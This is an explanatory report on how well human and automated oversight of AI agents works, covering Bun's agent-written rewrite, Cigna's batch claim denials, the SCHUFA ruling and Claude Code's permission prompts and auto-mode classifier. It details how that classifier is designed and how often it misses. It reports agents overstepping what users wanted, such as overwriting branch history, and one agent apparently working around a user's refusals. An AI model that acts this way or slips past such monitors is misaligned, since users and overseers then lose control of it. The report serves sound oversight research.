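The test suite was probably the most important check. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on whether Bun itused Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, they make over 1.38 million assertions, which are checks that a result is as expected. Sumner merged the rewrite only after confirming that the tests were really running and that all of them passed on all six platforms. An agent can also get a test to pass by disabling it, but Sumner reports that the rewrite skipped or deleted none.

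Sumner mostly supervised the process. He spent about three hours working with Claude on rules for the translation and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then watched the output for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, so that they wouldn't repeat the mistake in hundreds of other files.

At least 19 regressions, faults that the old version didn't have, got past all of this. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig the code inside a check always ran, but in Rust it was left out of the version built for users. Developers who tested the debugging version therefore saw nothing wrong, but in the users' version the fault broke a feature that updates web pages during development in some projects. Sumner has since fixed all 19, and he counts 128 old bugs that the new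 version fixes.

That is a good result for a million lines, but the 19 faults are only those people had found by July. Two reviewers may also catch fewer faults than expected. If each misses 30% of faults independently, only 9% get past both, but if they are copies of one model and overlook the same things, nearly 30% could get past both. The tests matter so much here because they can catch faults that both copies miss.

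Few companies could copy the method for ordinary work. A translation is correct if it does exactly what the old program does, and Bun already had an enormous set of tests to check that. A new feature has no old program to match and no existing tests. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass.

Sumner also kept merging separate from release. After the merge, his team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and automated tests with random input, and offered it as a preview version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer, checked this independently and found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

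The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work by hand. Nobody has tested that estimate, but even a much smaller saving would give other companies a reason to try the same approach.

### Releases that depend on tests alone

In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees about how they test their agents. According to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, 66% said their companies already permit "some production deployment without human review" or are building systems to do so within twelve months. Only 5% fully trust the automated evaluations that would decide what gets deployed. Machine Learning Times reported that half had released an agent that passed internal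 tests and then failed a customer.

The 66% combines companies that have removed human review somewhere with companies that only plan to, and "some" deployment could mean one minor internal tool. The survey's phrase "agent changes" most naturally means changes to the companies' own agents, such as a new model or new instructions. So the figure probably doesn't mean that two thirds of companies let agents put code into their products unreviewed.

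The respondents also chose to take part, and VentureBeat calls the results directional. Five percent of 157 is about eight people. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share with full trust had nearly tripled in the July survey, yet just under half of companies still reported an agent that passed its tests and then failed a customer. The increase came mainly from companies that hadn't yet had such a failure. Their trust may be justified, or they may have been lucky so far, like the manufacturer whose 40-query pilot had a 92% chance of going well.

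Still, a company could plausibly doubt its tests and rely on them anyway if it thinks that human review is too slow, or that tired reviewers wouldn't catch much more than the tests do.

### Amazon's senior engineers

According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon then held a mandatory meeting about the failures, based on internal emails and briefings obtained by the Financial Times. One briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

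According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. This rule is stricter than ordinary pull-request review because it specifies who has to approve the change.

Amazon disputed that AI-written code was to blame. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that the root cause was an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. It had given a similar explanation for two outages at its cloud business in December 2025. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon called those outages "extremely limited" and treated them as an access problem.

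How much a sign-off can help depends on which explanation is right. If an engineer misunderstands a system, the resulting change may still look reasonable, and a second junior engineer might approve it. A senior engineer who knows the system is more likely to spot the misunderstanding. That supports Amazon's rule even if the AI wrote no faulty code. But if the problem was that a tool or a person had too much access, narrowing that access would be a stronger remedy.

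The rule also requires Amazon to know which changes are AI-assisted. This is easy when an agent submits the code under its own name, as Copilot's agent does on GitHub. It is harder when an engineer asks a chatbot for advice and types the change herself, which seems closer to what Amazon says happened.

Reviewing the code also takes time. If a senior engineer signs off for five juniors who each open 44 pull requests a month, the average that He and colleagues found, the senior engineer has 220 to review each month, or about ten every working day. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take more than three hours a day. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to the Financial Times. If its senior engineers can't spare those hours, they will either delay the changes or approve many of them without much reading.

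## Recommendations that a person must sign

Some decisions, such as refusing a loan or an insurance claim, must legally be made by a person. A company that lets an agent recommend these decisions can break the law if the person signs without reviewing the case, even if every recommendation was correct.

The two best-documented examples involve older algorithms that, unlike agents, did not plan their own work or use tools. An American insurer's system compared medical bills with a list, and a German credit agency's system calculated scores. The cases are useful because journalists and courts examined what people did in each process, which companies rarely disclose about their agents.

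### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. It describes PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that the health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. According to internal documents and former employees, it worked like this:

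1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures that it accepted for each illness.
2. After treating a patient, a clinic sent in a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
3. If the codes matched the list, the software could approve payment automatically. If they didn't, it marked the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.
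5. The patient received a letter with the doctor's signature, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said of the batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The denials took about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if the doctors had spent two minutes on each claim.

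Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the monthly totals also suggest that reviews were very short. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

The savings depended on this speed. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passed through a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small bills without looking at them. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review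 would have cost.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even if every appeal succeeded, appeals would correct no more than one denial in twenty. ProPublica reports that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, gave a figure for a different group, denied requests for approval before treatment, of which about 80% are overturned on appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate may be lower among people who paid instead, but nobody reviewed their claims.

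A second human review didn't always help either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said the review takes place after treatment and so doesn't stop anyone from getting care. PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to a Cigna statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is powered by an algorithm.

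In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers say that the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They add that the coverage policies rest on peer-reviewed evidence, which let the doctors work efficiently. This is a reasonable defence of the list. If experts have already settled that a test is useless for a certain illness, a doctor can quickly confirm that a claim falls under the rule. But the doctor's review is meant to catch patients whom the rule doesn't fit, and the evidence that a patient is unusual is normally in the file.

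Patients in California sued in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of their case to continue. At that stage a court assumes the accusations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so Judge Dale Drozd did not find that they were true.

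The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. According to the judge, Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicts with the plans' plain language. Cigna also argued that it had complied with California law because its doctors could approve or deny each claim. The judge was not persuaded, because doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

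The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's lawyers, he found that the patients could point to nothing in their plans that required Cigna to cover their treatment. So Cigna may have been entitled to refuse these bills and still have broken its duties in how it refused them. The judge also removed three of the six patients from the rest of the case, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their claims.

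By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the two patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on how long the doctors took or what they looked at.

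### When a score is already a decision

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete data that OQ believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

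OQ relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

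If the lender had made the only decision, and an employee had taken part in it, Article 22 might not have applied to anyone. The Court looked at the score itself and asked whether it met each condition:

1. **Was it a decision?** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **Was it solely automated?** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data without a person's involvement. This was also profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
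3. **Did it seriously affect the person?** According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refuses a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The score therefore counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

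The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid one. The Court also didn't specify how much influence is too much. A lender that always refuses applicants below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but this is less obvious if the lender weighs the score against a person's income and employment history.

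### A loan agent under the same test

Suppose a bank buys an agent from a software company. The agent collects bank statements, checks employers' details and ranks 1,000 applications for personal loans. It recommends approving the top 400. A loan officer must sign every approval and refusal, and over a month she changes 4 of the 1,000 recommendations.

The ranking is probably a decision in the Court's broad sense, since it evaluates applicants and sorts them into those who should and shouldn't get a loan. No person takes part in producing it. Being refused a loan seriously affects the applicant, and the officer follows the agent in 99.6% of cases, which is good evidence that she draws strongly on the ranking. If the software company runs the agent and sends its rankings to the bank, the company is in much the same position as SCHUFA and couldn't avoid Article 22 just by saying that the bank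 decides.

If the bank runs the agent itself, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because applicants can ask the bank for an explanation. But the bank's own decision may then be solely automated. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. An officer who signs 600 refusals without opening the applications would struggle to meet that standard.

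The officer may change few recommendations because the agent makes few errors, so the 99.6% doesn't show whether she or the agent decides. To find out, the bank has to measure what she does before signing.

### How to tell whether approval is real

**Actual autonomy** is how much an agent decides in practice. It exceeds the level stated in company policy when human approval is a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a way for banks to record the difference. It defines five levels of autonomy, from T0 for a system that can't act to T4 for one that acts without approval within limits that software enforces.

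The most difficult boundary is between T2 and T3. At T2, a person approves every material action and can see which specific account or record it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or a defined danger arises. Even if the software requires approval, Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent as T3 if its logs show that people consistently approve by reflex.

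They suggest four main kinds of evidence, each of which could mislead a bank that relied on it alone:

| Evidence | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| approval time | the officer signs within seconds | the case is simple, or she read the file earlier |
| edit rate | she almost never changes a recommendation | the agent is usually right |
| rejection rate | she almost never refuses one | the agent is usually right |
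| harmless test items | she approves recommendations that are known to be wrong | the test errors were unusually hard to find |

The test items are the most informative because they measure the officer's catch rate directly. The bank inserts some incorrect recommendations into her normal work, and the software stops any she approves from taking effect. If she rejects 30 of 50, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 74%. Small tests can be falsely reassuring, since an officer who catches all of 20 test items could still be missing about one error in seven.

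The errors also have to resemble those that matter. An officer could spot a loan to an applicant aged 212 at a glance, so catching it wouldn't show that she checks the documents. A better test is an application where the agent has counted a one-off bonus as monthly salary, which she can discover only by opening the bank statement. A test of Cigna's medical directors would have needed claims whose codes didn't match the list but whose files showed a good reason for the treatment, because a doctor who saw only the codes would have denied them all.

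Hsu and colleagues argue that even an independent assessor needs the approval logs from the actual deployment, because reviewers' attention depends on their workload, the design of the screen and how long they have used the system. A bank can't rely on its supplier's results or on a test from the week it introduced the agent. But Hsu and colleagues don't say how fast an approval is too fast, or how many test items a reviewer must catch. They also report no trial showing that banks can reliably classify their agents this way.

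The classification affects which other safeguards a bank needs. Designers who expect a person to check every action may not teach the agent when to stop and ask. If the loan officer then approves everything by reflex, the agent acts as freely as a T3 agent but doesn't ask for help as a T3 agent would. Such a bank might be safer with an agent that openly decides small loans alone, up to a strict limit, and passes the rest to an officer who has time to read them. Hsu and colleagues similarly write that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback.

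### Laws that require a person

California law allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The patients suing Cigna rely on this rule. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 forbids AI tools from making such denials and requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This requirement makes the law much harder to satisfy by signing denials in batches.

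In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing decisions made only by AI. Its effect will depend heavily on what counts as "only". If a manager clicking to approve a dismissal is enough to count as a human decision, an employer can comply without changing much. If courts ask how strongly the manager relied on the AI, as the EU Court of Justice did with credit scores, the employer will need evidence that the manager considered the employee's case.

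Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, including those that assess consumers' creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision for most uses, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including credit scoring and hiring, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to those systems.

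Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a bad system by pointing to the employee who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, that employee takes the blame even though managers chose the system.

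Green wrote about governments, but the argument fits Cigna well. A doctor's signature on a letter suggests to the patient that a doctor considered the case, and may discourage an appeal. The patient-message simulation also supports his first objection, since the physicians missed most of the faulty drafts despite being told to review every one.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The test items that Hsu and colleagues propose could provide some of the evidence that oversight works, though a good catch rate wouldn't show that using the algorithm is appropriate.

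The best reply to Green is that a rule requiring a human decision can protect people even when reviewers are poor at finding errors. The rule gives the people affected grounds to sue. Without the promise that a medical director would decide, and the California law behind it, Cigna's patients would have had little to challenge once their claim for benefits failed. The rule also makes each denial more expensive. Before PxDx, Cigna paid for the nerve test without review, partly because having a doctor refuse it properly would have cost too much. Judge Drozd similarly wrote that requiring a licensed professional makes insurers more likely to pay more claims.

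This reply works only if courts and regulators treat signing without a real review as a violation. Otherwise a company can keep the signature and avoid the cost of reviewing. The reply is also stronger for insurance than for lending, because an insurer that finds review too expensive may pay the bill, while a bank may stop offering small loans.

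## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic made Claude Code, its coding agent, ask programmers by default to approve the commands it runs on their computers, though no law requires this. During 2026 the company measured how people used the prompts, concluded that many weren't really checking what they approved, and had a second model make most of the decisions. Few companies have documented loosening a limit in this much detail, although most of the figures come from Anthropic itself.

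### A prompt for every command

Under Claude Code's original settings, the agent had to ask before every file write and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls these settings purposefully conservative. To fix a failing test, the agent might ask to run the test, change a line, install a missing package and run the test again. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that a larger job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts. Of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026, 15 used approvals of this kind.

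The prompt is an enforced limit because the software doesn't run the command until the user approves it. But users can turn off prompts for a type of command by clicking "don't ask again" or adding a rule to their settings file, and they can turn off all prompts by starting Claude Code in bypass mode. The option that starts bypass mode has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments. A sandbox can also replace many prompts, but users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to reach.

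### How users loosened the limit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. High approval rates are not proof that users are careless, since most of the commands may have been safe.

Anthropic compares the prompts with the plans Claude can present for approval before starting a whole task. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. They also have more reasons to reject a plan, because it can be safe and still not be what they wanted. A request to run the tests rarely gives them much to dispute.

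The settings files are better evidence that users had given up on the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. A rule that allows Python allows any program written in Python, including one that deletes the user's files. According to Anthropic, 43% have broad rules of this type, and another 5% allow any shell command.

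Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with no approval requirement. The 25% is more worrying, because the 62% includes anyone who once exempted a harmless command, which is sensible. However, some of the users who started in bypass mode may have been working in isolated environments, as Anthropic advises.

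Users also tend to loosen the limit as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a February 2026 Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* by McCain, Millar and colleagues, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

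This can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits files, because the user can usually reverse a bad edit. It is less useful when the agent deletes a database, which may happen before the user notices. The study also can't show how much of the change came from growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that the default required manual approval, so some users may have taken a while to set the product up the way they wanted.

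### Why people approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107 people, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

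Fewer than half of the respondents said they read the requests carefully. They were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

The interviews suggest that much of this is deliberate. One participant complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third was concerned about permissions at first but, after seeing so many similar requests, "stopped caring".

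Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A user who has approved the same command forty times may trust it, or may have stopped reading the prompts after the first few. If the software then offers to allow the command permanently, a user who clicks out of fatigue can create a standing rule. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about "always allow" buttons, which widen an agent's access over time with nothing to narrow it again.

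In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. This is a good use of limited attention, but it only works if the user can tell from the prompt that the action is risky.

A user often can't tell from a permission prompt what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 97 of them about Claude Code. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever setup.py contains, which even a careful user can't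 know without opening the file.

These reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since few people report a command they refused. They do suggest that prompts fail both because users tire of them and because some don't give users enough information to judge the command. These problems need different remedies. A company can reduce fatigue by asking less often, but that doesn't make an uninformative prompt easier to judge.

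*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a redesigned permission prompt. Suppose a user tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The redesigned prompt repeats the user's original restriction, states that the file was built from raw invoice rows, and links to the evidence.

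Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for those with the new design. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological list of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the difference between the list and the new design could be due to chance.

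Users also took longer to decide with the better prompt, a median of 33.2 seconds against 16.3 with the conventional one. Over a session with 100 prompts, that would add roughly 28 minutes, and users who already resent the clicking would have more reason to turn the prompts off. Prompts like these seem practical only if they appear rarely.

Anthropic itself wrote in March that clicking "approve" so often leads to approval fatigue. An international report on managing the risks of agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which says that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and also gives users a reason to provide less of it. The report adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit tired reviewers.

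### How auto mode decides

Anthropic chose to ask much less often. Auto mode, which it launched on 24 March 2026, is a setting in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replaces most permission prompts. It works roughly like this:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that are unlikely to do lasting harm. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes afterwards. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
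2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it examines the action again with more reasoning.
3. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

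The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked closest. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

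The check is an enforced limit, but a model decides what it stops, much as the user used to.

Anthropic published its first test results for the system in March. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine.

The second, slower look explains both numbers. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed only 6.6% of overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut unnecessary blocks to about a twentieth. That trade may well be worth it, because users would probably go back to bypass mode if the agent hit a false block every dozen actions.

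The sample is also small, at 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history, and the classifier accepted it.

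This gives some support to Wang and colleagues, who argue that people can't be removed from these decisions. A request such as "fix this bug" often leaves out what the user would consider going too far, and no model can recover information the user never gave. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Auto mode already came close to doing so when they collected their data in April, although it keeps fixed rules and can return to the user.

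At this stage, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic was arguing that few people belonged to the careful group. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

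Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from 89% to just under 90%.

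The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of that command at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been faster or less careful from the start.

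By the formula from the first section, if agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions, reviewers who catch 13.6% let 864 through, while a classifier that catches 89% lets 110 through. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much damage as under the reviewers. It will probably attempt somewhat more, since *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. But much of that is the same work with fewer pauses, so it doesn't imply nine times as many actions.

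### How far the result applies

Anthropic designed the experiment, sells the product and wanted to change the default, so an independent replication would be useful. But those interests hardly justify dismissing a difference of 75 percentage points. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points.

The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers weren't working on their own code or computers and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. A programmer has much more reason to stop a command that would erase her own work. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was watching, and they may not have had the deadlines that people have at work. The true rate for ordinary users is probably higher than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much higher.

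Human reviewers have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

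| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | half of requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, redesigned prompt | half of requests | 75.8% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the requests and participants differed. But people did far better when bad requests were common and reviewing them was the whole task. In Anthropic's experiment, as in real use, the testers were trying to get something else done and had little reason to expect trouble. It is the most realistic of these experiments in this respect, and the higher rates probably reflect what people can do under favourable conditions more than what they do at work.

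Even a rate of 75.8% would be below the classifier's 89%. But the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were obvious by design, and they may have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overreach, where the agent is pursuing the user's goal and the issue is whether the user agreed to the method. In March the classifier missed 17% of real overreach cases. No study has fairly compared people and the classifier on such cases. The 52 cases couldn't be used for this, because an employee's refusal was one of the ways a case got into the set.

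Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to share data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

These percentages don't measure how often serious harm happens in either mode, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The flagged sessions would include 63 cases of serious harm in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would have more cases despite its lower percentage. These totals are invented. Anthropic didn't publish the real ones, which may favour auto mode.

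Users also chose their own mode in those months. If they followed Anthropic's advice and reviewed risky production work by hand, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual review worked just as well. The comparison fits Anthropic's conclusion but would be weak evidence on its own.

Anthropic also had two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, test auto mode against hostile inputs. Neither test included human reviewers, so they provide little evidence of whether the classifier is better than a person.

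### Who should see the blocked actions

A company could also use a classifier to choose which actions the user reviews. The user would then see a few suspicious requests instead of a hundred routine ones, and might read them carefully.

Yan tested this with a second group of participants. A model reviewed the 18 actions, let 8 go ahead and sent 10 to the participant. The 10 were the seven overreaching actions and three that the task required. But the participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly below the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed every action themselves. Having fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter.

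Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who lets the agent add $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance, even though she never asked for it. A session with 18 prompts is also too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show how much shorter queues would help people over a working day.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests the agent asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the worst result of the three groups. Setting rules in advance doesn't stop people from approving too much if most of the rules are set to "ask".

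Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of this problem by usually sending a blocked action back to the agent. The user often doesn't see the action, so she can't approve it out of habit. But the agent then looks for another route, and the user may not know whether that route respects the reason for the block. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described a similar experience with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and he believed it had worked around his refusals. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to get around the block, but this is only an instructed limit. The classifier also checks the new attempt if it falls outside the fixed rules.

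### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an experimental option to the default in less than five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, for users who turn it on |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
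| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |

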